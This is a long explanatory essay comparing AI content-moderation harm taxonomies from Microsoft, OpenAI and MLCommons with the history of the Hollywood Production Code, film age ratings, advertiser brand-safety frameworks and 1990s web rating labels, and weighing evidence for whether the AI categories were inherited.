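# What AI Harm Taxonomies Inherit from Film Ratings and Advertiser Brand-Safety Rules

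## What a harm taxonomy is and how one can be inherited

A harm taxonomy is a list of categories of content or conduct that its makers consider harmful, with definitions and sometimes severity levels. AI developers use these lists to decide what a chatbot or an image generator should refuse to produce, and the lists commonly include sexual content, violence, hate and self-harm. Companies were writing similar lists long before these AI systems existed. Hollywood studios agreed on what films could show, largely to keep government censors away, and later replaced those rules with age ratings. Advertisers agreed on which web pages and videos their advertisements should avoid. It matters whether AI developers took their categories from these older schemes or arrived at similar ones independently, because a list made for one purpose can omit harms that matter for another.

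Suppose a writer asks an AI system for a scene in a teenage drama in which a boy brings his father's handgun to a party and shoots a classmate in the shoulder during an argument.

An American film rater could not rate the request itself, because the Motion Picture Association's *Classification and Rating Rules* (2020) provide for a rating only after raters have watched the finished film. Once a director had filmed the scene, the rating would depend largely on how the film showed the wound. Under the industry's *Ratings Guide*, a film rated PG-13, which strongly cautions parents of children under 13, may include some blood if it does not linger on the details. Violence with clearly visible injuries, such as gunshot wounds, points to an R, which bars anyone under 17 who comes without a parent or guardian. The subject matter would count for less, because a theme alone cannot raise a film's rating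 above PG-13.

An advertiser would want to know whether to run a commercial before or beside the episode. The advertising trade splits that decision into brand safety, which keeps advertisements away from content that nearly all advertisers consider unacceptable, and brand suitability, which grades the remaining sensitive content by risk so that each advertiser can choose how much to accept. GARM's *Brand Safety Floor + Suitability Framework*, the shared standard of an advertising alliance that closed in August 2024, put dramatic depictions of injury or weapons use in entertainment at "medium risk". A toy maker might decline the slot, while a game publisher might take it. If the camera dwelt on the wound, the scene could count as a graphic depiction of wilful harm and fall below the floor, where no advertisement should run.

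Microsoft's AI content filter grades violent scenes in written fiction as "low" if they do not glorify violence. The default policies that Microsoft applies to the models in its cloud block only content graded "medium" or higher, so the script should pass. A storyboard frame of the same moment might not, because Microsoft grades images of guns "in use against a target" as medium and images of a "shooting event" as high. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide defines violence as content that "depicts death, violence, or physical injury" and makes no exception for fiction. The guide's worked example is a single frame from a war film, which OpenAI's filter flags.

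### The parts of a taxonomy

Several of these schemes have a category called "Violence", but their definitions differ considerably, so comparing only the names makes the schemes look more alike than they are. Microsoft's definition includes weapons and stalking, while GARM gave arms and ammunition a separate category. The film guide treats self-harm as a kind of violent content, but Microsoft and OpenAI list it separately.

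Severity levels divide a category by degree. Films have five ratings from G to NC-17, and GARM had the floor and three levels of risk above it. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, the OpenAI paper on the taxonomy behind its moderation filter, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used subcategories as severity levels. For violence, the lowest level covers neutral depictions in context, the next covers threats or support for violence, and the highest covers extremely graphic violence. Besides a moral reason for the subcategories, they gave the practical reason that subcategories reduced disagreement among the people who labelled the training examples.

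A person or a program then has to apply the list. Film raters are parents, who vote, discuss the film and vote again. An AI service uses a classifier, a program that scores how likely a text, image or video is to belong to a category, and blocks or flags anything that scores above a threshold. OpenAI's scores run from 0 to 1 and measure the classifier's confidence, not the severity of the content. The war-film frame's score of 0.86 for violence reflects fairly high confidence that it showed violence.

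The threshold for flagging content is easy to misjudge. In *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer complained that the filter had flagged an image for violence at a score of 0.35. The developer wanted to avoid false positives, meaning acceptable content that a classifier wrongly flags, such as harmless pictures that include a weapon or a skull. The war-film frame scored 0.38 for graphic violence and was not flagged in that category. If both results came from the same version of the classifier, the two categories have different thresholds, and the one for violence is below the 0.5 that a newcomer might assume. OpenAI advises developers to use the scores as signals for their own policies, not as automatic decisions to block. Microsoft's thresholds are severity levels instead of scores, and its documentation contradicts itself by calling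 the "low" setting the least restrictive while describing it as the one that flags the most content.

Most taxonomies also have exceptions for context. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, allows a chatbot to write characters who say things it may not say itself. For example, it can write a robber who urges on an accomplice, though it should not itself encourage a bank robbery. The party scene would pass under these rules, since a response violates the violence category only if it enables, encourages or endorses a violent crime. Markov and colleagues left exceptions for context to whoever uses the filter. They label "I will kill you" as violence but note that it may be unobjectionable in fiction.

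Rating systems differ in how much content they judge at once. Film raters judge a whole film, so they can consider a brutal scene in context. AILuminate tests one prompt and one response at a time. In advertising, the unit is disputed. The Media Rating Council, which audits advertising measurement in the United States, set requirements in 2018 for checking individual pages and videos, but found by October 2025 that few organisations had submitted to an audit against them. It now restricts firms that check only whole sites or apps from describing that service as brand safety. PPC Land reported that the grace period ended on April 18, 2026.

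### Whom the list protects

Every taxonomy is also meant to protect a child, a brand, the company that runs the service, or a victim, though its text may not specify which.

Film ratings are meant to inform an audience. Raters try to predict what most American parents would think of a film, and a rating fails when it surprises a parent. Under the Motion Picture Association's rules, raters do not decide what filmmakers may include or assess a film's quality or social value, and they do not mean even NC-17, the rating that excludes all children, as a negative judgment.

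ISBA, which represents British advertisers, describes the goal of brand-safety rules as preventing any association with content that could damage the reputations of all brands. This explains why GARM's standard gave breaking news about a death the same "medium risk" rating as a drama about one, which would look strange in a theory of harm. The shared rating is reasonable for a brand, since audiences may be just as uneasy seeing an ad beside either, but it ignores how useful the news report may be to a citizen.

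Other lists aim to prevent injury, and they start from damage to people. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024) defines a harm as physical, psychological or other damage to third parties from the use of a system, and its annotators mark each harm as actual or potential. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* similarly separates incidents, where harm has happened, from hazards, where it could. techUK, a British technology trade body, summarises the OECD's harms as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights, and damage to property or the environment.

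The difference matters most for depicted harm, which is harm that content shows or describes rather than causes. A murder in a film, a news report, a history lesson or a survivor's memoir is depicted harm. Parents may want a warning about all four and advertisers may want to avoid them, so a category for depicted violence serves both groups reasonably well. But if a developer uses the same category to prevent injury, the filter will block harmless fiction and testimony and allow conversations that hurt someone in polite, clean language.

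Egal and Taskin (2026), in *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says*, give the best evidence for the second kind of mistake. They read the definitions of 174 categories in 17 taxonomies, including Microsoft's, OpenAI's and AILuminate's. Of the 144 categories they could code, 104 describe the model's output, 25 the user's intent, and 15 the user's own situation or the system's effect on the user. None covers a child who tells a chatbot that another person is hurting her. Several taxonomies list child abuse, but as material a model must not produce or a request it must not fulfill. One children's benchmark has a category named for domestic harm and neglect, but the category is defined by what the chatbot must avoid saying.

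Egal and Taskin then sent five invented messages to six consumer chatbots. In one, a child lets slip something about violence at home while asking for homework help. None of the thirty replies included the kind of open follow-up question that specialists in interviewing children recommend. All six chatbots recognised abuse when a child said it was happening to a friend and asked how to keep it secret. Thirty replies to invented messages cannot show that the missing category caused the poor answers. The paper's audit of definitions is more reliable, and it shows that a list can mention child abuse repeatedly without having a category for an abused child.

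Makers of AI taxonomies disagree about how far content is harmful in itself. *KSAFE-MM* (2026), a safety benchmark for Korean culture, treats hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm as directly harmful "regardless of usage context". Ghosh and colleagues count sexual content as a contextual hazard, because it may be a desired feature in one product and unacceptable in an application for children, and they let users of their benchmark leave it out. They also concede that their taxonomy "was not developed for assessing the risk of actual harm". It classifies hazardous responses but does not measure how often they lead to injury.

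Commercial products mix these purposes. Markov and colleagues gave two reasons for filtering a model's output: developers want assurance that their models comply with their policies, and some customers need control over content for sensitive uses or "to reduce brand risk". The same violence score can therefore help a school protect its pupils or a retailer protect its reputation. Brand risk is also an advertiser's concern, but citing it does not show that the developer took its categories from advertisers.

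### Evidence that one list descends from another

Claims of inheritance are easy to make and hard to prove, and the evidence for them comes in three grades.

- In documented borrowing, the developer of the later list names the earlier scheme as a source. DPG Media's *Brand Suitability Controls* are a plain case within advertising: the publisher offers advertisers twelve categories to avoid and states that they come from GARM's framework.
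- Shared tools, staff or data show a route by which ideas could have travelled, without showing that they did. OpenAI, in its information for developers about the filter, names a hate-speech dataset from the white-supremacist forum Stormfront, a set of Reddit comments with labels for erotic content, and the "toxic comments" test set from Google's Jigsaw unit. Anyone who trains or tests a classifier on such data takes on some of the earlier labellers' judgments about what is toxic or erotic.
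- Resemblance only means that two lists look alike and nobody has found a connection.

AI harm taxonomies commonly document their borrowing from earlier work. *BELLS-O* (2026), an evaluation of AI filters, drew part of its eleven-category taxonomy from a review of thirteen earlier works, including the paper by Markov and colleagues. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes merging existing content-moderation taxonomies into one, with "viability of detection" among the criteria, so a harm's place on the list depended partly on whether software could detect it. KSAFE-MM describes its four content categories as following standards widely adopted by leading AI organisations. These papers document each taxonomy's immediate sources, but they don't establish where the first AI developer in the chain of borrowing got its categories, so a link back to film or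 advertising needs separate evidence.

A good rival explanation is that law and common morality also single out sex, violence and hatred, so people who start from the same criminal code and public opinion should end up with similar lists without reading each other's. Sexual material involving children is illegal so widely that its presence on two lists is not evidence of copying. Some AI taxonomies are open about their legal roots. Markov and colleagues have a subcategory for sexual activities that could be illegal in real life, and they explain in a footnote that it mostly follows American law. Ghosh and colleagues name several of their categories after crimes. Film raters aim to reflect the values of the majority of American parents, and an engineer in California who tried to guess what the public finds offensive would be drawing on much the same opinion.

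The familiar list of harms is not inevitable, even when different groups arrive at it independently. Ai2's *Risks & Harms Taxonomy Resources for Foundation Models* collects 26 schemes, and some have no category for sex or violence. One divides harms into representational, allocative, quality-of-service, interpersonal and social-system harms. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) built its taxonomy from social media posts about AI, and its twelve broad groups include hallucinations and the risks of autonomous agents. Still, these researchers were looking for what goes wrong with AI in society, and a team asked to write a content filter might well have chosen sex, violence and hate.

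Agreement on details that neither law nor morality dictates would count against convergence. Scholars similarly use shared errors to work out which manuscript a scribe copied, because two scribes can independently get a word right but seldom make the same odd mistake. In taxonomies, the equivalent would be a shared peculiar boundary between categories, a run of identical wording or an unusual exception. Film ratings and GARM's standard both have a category for swearing, but OpenAI's thirteen moderation categories do not. This is a small piece of evidence against inheritance, since it means OpenAI cannot have copied either list whole.

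Microsoft and GARM are harder to compare. Both grade content as low, medium or high, and both treat educational and scientific material leniently. But those labels are obvious choices, and most people would make allowances for a textbook. The two taxonomies differ on news, where a shared peculiarity might have suggested inheritance. Microsoft names media among the contexts in which violent terms can be "safe", while GARM put breaking news at medium risk, alongside drama. These features alone show a resemblance but don't establish inheritance.

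## Hollywood's Production Code and the ratings that replaced it

American film studios began writing lists of forbidden content in the 1920s, when government censors were already cutting their films. About half a dozen states, including New York, Pennsylvania and Ohio, and many cities had boards that inspected films before cinemas could show them. The boards often disagreed, so a studio might have to cut the same film in several ways. A film distributor had challenged Ohio's board as a violation of free speech, but the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *Mutual Film v. Industrial Commission of Ohio* (1915) that showing films was a business and did not share the freedom of the press.

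Scandals then gave politicians a reason to propose more boards. In 1921 prosecutors charged the comedian Roscoe Arbuckle with manslaughter over the death of an actress, and newspapers made the case a national story before a jury acquitted him. A few months after he was charged, someone shot and killed the director William Desmond Taylor. In 1922 the studios founded a trade association, now the Motion Picture Association, and hired Will Hays, a former postmaster general, to convince legislators that the industry could police itself.

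The studios wanted to keep state and city censors away, so Hays's staff drew up a list of subjects to avoid, based largely on the cuts those censors most often demanded. The Motion Picture Producers and Distributors of America's *The Don'ts and Be Carefuls* (1927) named eleven subjects that films should leave out, however a director treated them. They included profanity, the drug trade, childbirth, venereal disease, "sex perversion", which in practice meant homosexuality, and "miscegenation", which meant sex between black and white people.

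The Production Code of 1930 was longer and had religious authors. Martin Quigley, a Catholic layman who published a trade paper for cinema owners, promoted the idea, and Daniel Lord, a Jesuit priest, wrote much of it. According to *Early Hollywood Censorship Code Adopted*, from Today in Civil Liberties History, the 1930 version had no means of enforcement and almost no effect on films.

Catholic bishops changed that in 1934 by organising the Legion of Decency, and millions of people signed its pledge to stay away from indecent films. Facing a boycott, the studios set up the Production Code Administration under Joseph Breen, also a Catholic, and agreed to pay a $25,000 fine for releasing a film without its certificate. The large studios also owned most of the best city cinemas, so an uncertified film had few places to earn money. Breen's staff read scripts before shooting began, so much of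 what they removed was never filmed.

### Whose morality the Code contained

The Code looks like a technical specification. It has twelve numbered headings, from crimes against the law to "repellent subjects" such as surgical operations, and many are divided into lettered rules. The section on murder, for example, has separate rules on imitation, brutal detail and revenge.

*The Motion Picture Production Code of 1930 (Hays Code)* (Motion Picture Producers and Distributors of America, 1930) includes a long statement of reasons that is plainly theological. The Code told filmmakers not to ridicule natural law, which it defined as the law "written in the hearts of all mankind". It described "impure love" as love that society had always regarded as wrong and "divine law" had banned. It also sorted sins by their effect on an audience. According to the Code, murder, cruelty and lying repel people,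 so filmmakers could treat them with "less care". Sexual sins needed great care because they attract people, as did revenge and glamorous banditry.

That is an explicit argument for being stricter about sex than about killing, made decades before the modern dispute over film ratings. The Production Code still restricted the use of firearms to "the essentials", and it warned that audiences could grow used to murder and brutality through repetition.

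American law explains the Code's ban on miscegenation better than Catholic doctrine does. About thirty states outlawed marriage between races in 1930, while the Church did not forbid it, and the ban was already on the 1927 list that Hays's staff had built from censors' demands. The Code never mentions race in its reasons for the rules on sex, and it lists miscegenation between forced prostitution and venereal disease as though all three were the same kind of item.

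The Production Code also banned some subjects outright. A film could include adultery if the plot needed it and the film did not justify it, but it could not include a gay character or a love affair between a black man and a white woman, whatever the plot. When Samuel Goldwyn filmed Lillian Hellman's play *The Children's Hour* as *These Three* in 1936, he had to change the rumour that ruins two schoolteachers from one about a lesbian relationship to one about an affair with a man.

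By 1945, under an amended rule on profanity, the administration refused to approve dozens of expressions, including "alley cat" for a woman, "fanny" and jokes about travelling salesmen. For ten ethnic slurs, the studios agreed only that the administration "may take cognizance" of the offence these words gave to American audiences and particularly to foreign ones. Much like an advertiser, the studios were concerned about customers, and the text did not address what the words did to the people they described.

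### From one code for everyone to ratings by age

The studios lost their main means of enforcing the code in 1948, when an antitrust ruling led them to sell their cinemas. New York later withdrew the licence for Roberto Rossellini's short film *The Miracle* for being sacrilegious. In *Burstyn v. Wilson* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that the First Amendment protects films, reversing its 1915 position. State boards could no longer ban a film for offending a religion, so the studios had less to fear from them and lost much of their reason for having a code.

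In 1953 United Artists released the comedy *The Moon Is Blue* without a certificate and made money. The studios dropped the ban on miscegenation in 1956 and loosened the one on homosexuality in 1961. In 1966 Jack Valenti, the association's new president, replaced most of the Code with a much shorter set of standards.

Two years later the Supreme Court held in *Ginsberg v. New York* that a state could bar minors from buying material that adults had a right to buy. The ruling gave cities a legal model for classifying films by age, and the industry acted before they could use it widely. In November 1968 it introduced four ratings: G for general audiences, M (later PG) for mature audiences, R for restricted and X for adults only. *Frequently asked questions*, from the association's Classification and Rating Administration (CARA), still describes the ratings as a "voluntary, industry-led alternative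 to government censorship".

The Production Code accepted that mature people could watch some material without harm and suggested that special cinemas for adults might be an outlet for it, but no such cinemas existed. Age ratings solved this problem because studios no longer had to make every film suitable for all viewers.

There was also continuity between the Code and the ratings. CARA originally stood for Code and Rating Administration, and its first head, Eugene Dougherty, had worked for years under the Code. The ratings still covered sex, violence, drugs and profanity, but not respect for the clergy and the flag, as the Code had.

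Cutting also continued, because a producer could get a milder rating by removing footage. *The Contemporary Movie Rating System in America*, a chapter written in the system's early years, estimated that seven raters were in some way reshaping close to half of American commercial films. Its example is *Straw Dogs*, in which two men rape the main character's wife. She responds to the first assault with pleasure and to the second with horror. The released version omitted nearly all of the second, which reduced the sexual violence on screen but arguably made the film's message worse, because it left audiences with the rape that the victim appears to enjoy.

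### How a film gets its rating

CARA's board has eight to 13 raters, three of them senior, according to Deseret News (2025). Under the Motion Picture Association's rules, every rater must be a parent with no other tie to the entertainment industry, and new raters must have a child aged five to 15. Raters serve for up to seven years and must leave earlier if all their children reach 21. The association publishes the names of the chair and the senior raters but keeps the other raters' names secret to protect them from lobbying. Film companies pay for the system through fees that depend on a film's cost and the company's income.

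A producer can ask the chair for confidential advice on a script or a scene, but the raters disregard that advice when they judge the finished film. At least one senior rater watches the film with them. Each rater then fills in a preliminary ballot, the senior rater leads a discussion, and a simple majority decides the rating. On a final ballot, the raters each record the content they believe required that rating. If a producer submits several cuts in a row, the chair may space out the screenings so that the raters do not become desensitized to the material.

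The written rules for the three middle ratings are more exact about some subjects than others:

| | PG | PG-13 | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong language | Some profanity | One of the "harsher sexually-derived words", used as an expletive | A second such expletive, or one such word used in a sexual sense |
| Drugs | No drug use | Any drug use | Drug abuse |
| Nudity | Brief | More than brief, but generally not sexual | Sexually oriented |
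| Violence | Some | Generally not both realistic and extreme or persistent | Intense or persistent |

Raters can count swear words, but the rule on violence relies on adjectives, and its wording leaves room for long battles in a PG-13 film if they look unrealistic. A second strong expletive brings an R unless two-thirds of the raters vote that most parents would accept PG-13, while no number of bloodless shootings automatically brings an R. The expletive rule covers only sexual words, so racial slurs have no limit of their own, although raters can consider them when judging a film's language.

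Every rating except G comes with a descriptor, a short phrase such as "intense sequences of sci-fi violence", which lists only the content strong enough to have earned the rating. A film rated R for "sexual content" can therefore contain a good deal of PG-13-level violence that the descriptor omits, even though some parents mind violence more than sex.

The producer can accept the rating, submit a new cut or appeal. Independent companies can also release a film unrated, but members of the association cannot. A successful appeal lowers the rating by only one level. Each side has fifteen minutes for its main statement, and neither may mention the rating's effect on ticket sales or how other countries classified the film. Overturning a rating requires two-thirds of those voting to consider it "clearly erroneous".

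Studios and cinema companies hold most seats on the appeals board, although members must withdraw if they have an interest in the film. So parents with no industry ties assign the ratings, but the industry has the final decision. It seldom uses that power. CARA (2017) reported that there are usually fewer than a dozen appeals a year, from 800 to 900 films. CARA has since announced that a tied vote left *Infinity Pool* with an NC-17 in 2022 and that the board overturned the R for *Asteroid City* in 2023.

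### How the adults-only rating became a penalty

Two of today's five ratings were added later. The first, PG-13, was introduced in July 1984 after parents objected to violence in PG films. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *More gun violence seen in top-grossing PG-13 movies* (2013) names *Indiana Jones and the Temple of Doom*, released that May, as one of the films that prompted the objections. Before PG-13, raters had no option between PG, which only suggested parental guidance, and R, which restricted admission for everyone under 17.

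NC-17 was meant to fix a legal oversight. The association had registered its other ratings as trademarks but not X, so any distributor could apply an X without submitting a film. At first the rating was respectable enough that the X-rated *Midnight Cowboy* (1969) won the Academy Award for best picture. Then pornographers began using the letter as advertising, often as "XXX", and many newspapers and cinemas stopped accepting anything marked X. In 1990 the association replaced X with NC-17, which it registered. Nobody may now apply any of the five ratings without permission, which is why the association could object when Meta called Instagram's teen accounts "PG-13".

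The new name did not remove the stigma. According to Law Journal Newsletters (2011), an NC-17 film generally could not be advertised on television before 10 p.m., print advertisements for it were harder to place, and some cinemas were reluctant to show it. The Los Angeles Times' *This editorial is not yet rated* said the rating usually kept a film out of most large cinema chains. The Christian Science Monitor's *Ratings rehab* reported that after *Showgirls* failed with an NC-17 in 1995, studios and directors trimmed their films to avoid the rating.

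James argues in *The Failed NC-17 Rating, Screen Violence and Sexuality* that NC-17's commercial failure distorted the whole rating scale. Many directors are under contract to deliver an R, so whatever the raters consider NC-17 material disappears from ordinary cinemas. James argues that filmmakers could explore extreme violence within an R but could not do the same with sex. If James is right, the rating that was supposed to let adults see adult films has worked more like the old Code for sexual content.

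The boundary between PG-13 and R also matters financially. Yale Alumni Magazine's *PG or not PG* describes research by Olav Sorenson and a coauthor on 2,404 films that the website Kids-in-Mind had scored for content. On average, PG-13 films earned 76 percent more than R-rated ones. Among borderline films, those from big studios were 26 percent less likely to receive an R. Raters may be more lenient toward the companies that own the system, but large studios may also be better at trimming a film to just below the line. Sorenson calls this trimming the "game", and the website's scores might not reflect such small cuts.

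### The evidence on sex, violence and drift

Critics have long complained that raters punish sex more than violence. In 2002 the communication scholar Ron Leone tested this on films with two versions, one rated R and the other rated NC-17 or released unrated. He coded the footage missing from the R version and found more sex in it than violence. This is fairly direct evidence of what filmmakers had to cut to get an R, but it can't show how raters would have treated equally extreme scenes of each kind, since directors may have shot more sex that exceeded what an R allowed.

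Counts of violent acts suggest that a film's rating depends little on how much violence it contains. The Washington Times (2005) reported a University of California, Los Angeles, study of films whose ratings the association had attributed to violence. The R-rated films averaged 62 violent acts, the PG-13 films 55 and the PG films 56. The PG-rated *Jungle Book* had 97, more than the R-rated action film *True Lies*.

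Another complaint is that the ratings have become more lenient. Kimberly Thompson and Fumie Yokota of the Harvard School of Public Health compared the ratings of 1,906 films released from 1992 to 2003 with descriptions of their content from two independent review services. According to Esensten's *HSPH Finds Movies More Violent*, they found that PG films came to contain more violence and sex, PG-13 films more violence, sex and profanity, and R-rated films more sex and profanity. *The Santa Clause* received a PG in 1994, but its 2002 sequel received a G despite containing more sex and violence. These comparisons are reliable only if the review services kept their own standards constant. If the reviewers had also grown more tolerant, the real change would be larger than Thompson and Yokota measured.

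Valenti called the study "deeply flawed" because it assumed that society had not changed. He had a point by the system's own standard, since a rating that follows parents' opinions should change when those opinions do. But parents may not know that it has changed. Thompson warned that anyone who judged a PG-13 film by memories of PG-13 films from ten years earlier would be surprised.

*The Effectiveness of the Motion Picture Association of America's Rating System* (Nalkur, Jamieson and Romer, 2010) covered a longer period, coding 855 top-grossing films from 1950 to 2006 for how explicit the sex and violence were. Both became more explicit after the ratings began in 1968. Explicit sex stayed mostly within R, but violent films that would once have received an R increasingly received a PG-13. The two studies disagree about sex, perhaps because Thompson and Yokota included many less popular films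 and used reviewers' scores. The finding that ratings became more lenient toward violence is better supported, since both studies agree on it.

Brad Bushman and colleagues (2013) then looked at guns, using a database of 945 films, a random half of the 30 top-grossing films of each year from 1950 to 2012. Trained coders divided the films into five-minute segments and marked those with violence. For films from 1985 onward, they also marked segments in which someone fired a handheld gun at a living being to harm it. In 1985, PG-13 films had about as much gun violence as G and PG films. By 2012, the Annenberg Public Policy Center reported, the amount had more than tripled and exceeded that in R-rated films. The method captures little of what each shooting looked like. In a later update from the same centre, *Gun violence in PG-13 movies continues to climb past R-rated films*, a segment counted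 once however many shots it contained.

The researchers and the raters differ mainly over how violence looks. A PG-13 shooting usually leaves no visible wound, which makes it milder under the association's rules. Daniel Romer, a coauthor of the gun studies, takes nearly the opposite view. In Penn Today's *Does Hollywood Need a PG-15 Rating?* he accuses the industry of exploiting PG-13 by leaving out the "blood and suffering" and giving the shooters a justification. If a child learns from films that shooting people is clean and heroic, removing the blood may make the lesson worse.

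None of these studies measured the effects on the children who watched. Bushman and colleagues cite the "weapons effect", a finding that the sight of a gun can make people more aggressive, but psychologists still argue over how much violent entertainment contributes to real aggression. The content studies are strong evidence about what the labels cover, but much weaker evidence that the labels fail to protect children from harm.

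The 1990 article *Applying social science research to film ratings* had already identified the underlying problem, which is that the American system estimates what will offend parents, and that is not necessarily what harms children. It proposed a scheme based on harm instead. CARA has never aimed to rate films by harm, so a finding that its ratings predict harm poorly is a criticism of its goal more than of its raters.

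### What parents told the association

The association's main defence is that its raters judge parents' views accurately. Its repeated surveys do suggest that many parents share the board's strictness about sex. In an earlier survey of 1,488 parents, described in Reviewed's *MPAA Study*, 80 percent were very or extremely concerned about their children seeing graphic sex, compared with 64 percent for graphic violence. The Motion Picture Association's *American Parents' Views on Movie Ratings* (2026), which covered 1,502 parents of children aged five to 16, put the figures at 71 and 49 percent.

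In the same survey, parents rated 16 invented films from short descriptions. Nudity raised their ratings more than violence or swearing. A film with nothing objectionable scored 33 out of 100, within the range for PG, and adding a painting or sculpture of a nude raised the score to 39, at the low end of PG-13. A film could include one bloodless fist fight and still be rated PG.

In the survey, 83 percent of parents called the ratings accurate, and 85 percent said the films they had seen in the past year had the right rating. Of the 220 parents who said they had seen a wrongly rated film, 72 percent thought the rating was too soft and 12 percent thought it was too harsh. The most common reason they gave was violence.

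Some answers fit the association's rules less well. Only 43 percent of parents would accept the "F-word" in a PG-13 film, though the rules allow it once. Even fewer, 31 percent, would accept the "N-word", for which the rules set no specific number of uses. Gun violence seemed inappropriate for PG-13 to 63 percent of parents, yet Bushman and colleagues found a lot of it in films with that rating. Parents may imagine something bloodier than a superhero film when they read "gun violence", which would explain how they can object to it and still be generally satisfied.

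The surveys also can't fully separate parents' values from the ratings themselves. The PG-13 questions asked parents to answer from their experience with that rating, so parents who had learned what PG-13 meant from decades of PG-13 films were partly reporting the board's past decisions back to it. This makes it hard to tell whether the preference expressed in the 1930 Code survived through the institution, American culture or both.

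### The British alternative

Britain's film industry founded its own board in 1912, also to avoid a patchwork of local censorship. The British Board of Film Classification (BBFC) employs professional examiners and publishes guidelines on what it allows at each age for each issue. It revises them every few years after consulting the general public, including people without children. In response to research with about 12,000 people, the board made its 2024 guidelines stricter on some violence and on sex scenes at the border between its 12 and 15 ratings, and more relaxed on cannabis.

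The British categories also differ. The BBFC's *Star Wars* (2026) entry, for the film *The Mandalorian and Grogu*, has eight content headings. One is discrimination, which the American rules do not list. "Injury detail" is a separate heading from violence, so a British parent can learn that a film has many shootings but little gore. The American scale combines the two in a single judgment.

Since 1994, British law on video releases has also required the board to pay special regard to any harm a work may cause to its viewers or, through their behaviour, to society. Parliament listed crime, drugs, violence, horrific incidents and sex as subjects that could cause such harm. It did not specify how examiners should measure the harm, and since the research on violent entertainment remains in dispute, they too rely heavily on what the public considers acceptable.

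## Rating labels for web pages and advertising slots

In the mid-1990s the American computer industry turned content ratings into numbers that a web browser could read. It acted under a threat from Congress, much as the film studios had under the threat of more censorship boards. In 1994 Senators Joseph Lieberman and Herbert Kohl held hearings on violent computer games, and a draft law would have given the industry a year to devise its own ratings before Congress did. A coalition led by the Software Publishers Association founded the Recreational Software Advisory Council (RSAC) to rate games. In April 1996 the council adapted these ratings for websites under the name RSACi.

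The Communications Decency Act, which President Clinton signed in early 1996, made it a crime to display indecent material online where minors could see it, with penalties of up to two years in prison. Microsoft, Netscape and other companies had begun work on a voluntary alternative while Congress was still debating the bill. They joined forces in August 1995 under the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, and produced the Platform for Internet Content Selection (PICS). PICS defined a format for labels but no rating categories, so any organisation could use it for its own ratings.

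### How a page carried its label

The owner of a website filled in RSACi's online questionnaire, which converted the answers into a grade from 0 to 4 for each of four subjects. Martin, in *An Alternative to Government Regulation and Censorship*, sets out the scales:

| Grade | Violence | Nudity | Sex | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Harmless conflict | None | Romance | Inoffensive slang |
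| 1 | Fighting; creatures hurt or killed | Revealing clothes | Passionate kissing | Mild expletives |
| 2 | People hurt or killed, with a little blood | Partial | Touching while clothed | Stronger expletives |
| 3 | People hurt or killed, with gore | Frontal but not sexual | Sexual activity, not explicit | Vulgar or hateful language |
| 4 | Gratuitous violence, torture, rape | Frontal and provocative | Explicit sexual activity, sex crimes | Explicit sexual references, extreme hate |

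The owner then pasted a line of code into the page that software could read but visitors could not see. Martin's sample label contains the address of the page, the name of the person who rated it, an expiry date and the string "l 3 s 2 n 2 v 0". The letters stand for language, sex, nudity and violence, and the numbers mean that the page has vulgar or hateful language, touching between clothed people, partial nudity and no violence beyond harmless conflict. A parent using Microsoft's Internet Explorer 3.0 could set a maximum for each subject with a slider and lock the settings with a password. If the parent chose 2 for every subject, the browser would block this page only because its language is rated 3.

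The scales contain some odd moral groupings. Explicit sex between willing adults and a sex crime both get a 4 for sex, and only their violence grades might differ. Hate speech is graded as an extreme form of bad language, alongside obscene gestures and crude sexual references. Lasica (1997) reports in *X-Rated Ratings?* that calling a police officer a "pig" counted as an epithet and received a 3.

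RSACi covered much the same subjects as film ratings, but its designers presented it as an alternative to them. Martin, a computer scientist on RSAC's board, wrote that people were increasingly dissatisfied with the film system because it was secretive, lenient on violence and too hard on sex. *The Recreational Software Advisory Council*, a 1996 case study, called film ratings "judgmental" because they specified who could see a film without describing what was in it. RSACi described the content and left parents to decide what was suitable. The designers' rejection of the film industry's method is therefore documented, but any borrowing of its subjects is not.

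Film ratings influenced the PICS format more directly. *Rating Services and Rating Systems (and Their Machine Readable Descriptions)* (Miller, Resnick and Singer, 1996) uses the film scale from G to NC-17 as its example of a rating system. It also allows fractions in labels, partly because of PG-13. If the film industry had numbered G, PG and R as 1, 2 and 3 and allowed only whole numbers, it would have had to withdraw many labels when it added a rating between PG and R. With fractions, PG-13 could be 2.5. This documents film's influence on how ratings are numbered, but not on anyone's idea of harm.

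### Why the labels ignored context

Unlike the film system, RSACi had no panel to weigh a scene's purpose, and its questionnaire deliberately left purpose out. Martin conceded that a photograph of Michelangelo's *David* would get a 3 for nudity and that Shakespeare might get a 2 for language. Adding context would have multiplied the settings. A parent might accept violence at 4 in the news but only at 2 elsewhere, and would need a separate set of four sliders for each of news, art and education.

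Weinberg (1997), in *Rating the Net*, argued that better design could not solve this problem. A small group of raters who share an office and some values can apply a loose standard, such as whether nudity is artistic, fairly consistently. Millions of website owners cannot, so a system that relies on them needs hard rules about easily checked facts. Those rules produce consistent labels in categories that many parents do not want, because parents often care about the distinctions the rules leave out.

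RSACi's main rival, SafeSurf, had nine levels for most subjects, including "technical reference" and several grades of artistic treatment, but site owners had to judge for themselves whether their work was art. SafeSurf also had separate categories for heterosexual and homosexual themes, although it described the levels of both in identical words. The only practical effect of the split was to let parents set a stricter limit for gay content than for equally explicit straight content.

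A whole-film rating could also be appealed to a board. RSAC offered appeals to game companies for a fee, but only two had ever asked for one. A site owner who answered a fixed questionnaire had little to dispute except the questions. Owners fared worse with filtering companies that rated other people's sites because, as Weinberg noted, these companies kept their ratings secret. To learn a site's rating, an owner had to buy each program and look the site up.

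### The quarrel over news

News sites had the most trouble with ratings that ignored context. MSNBC began labelling its stories with RSACi in late 1996. Editors had to rate each story, and readers complained that reports of bombings and murders were rated 0 for violence. MSNBC stopped using the labels in March 1997.

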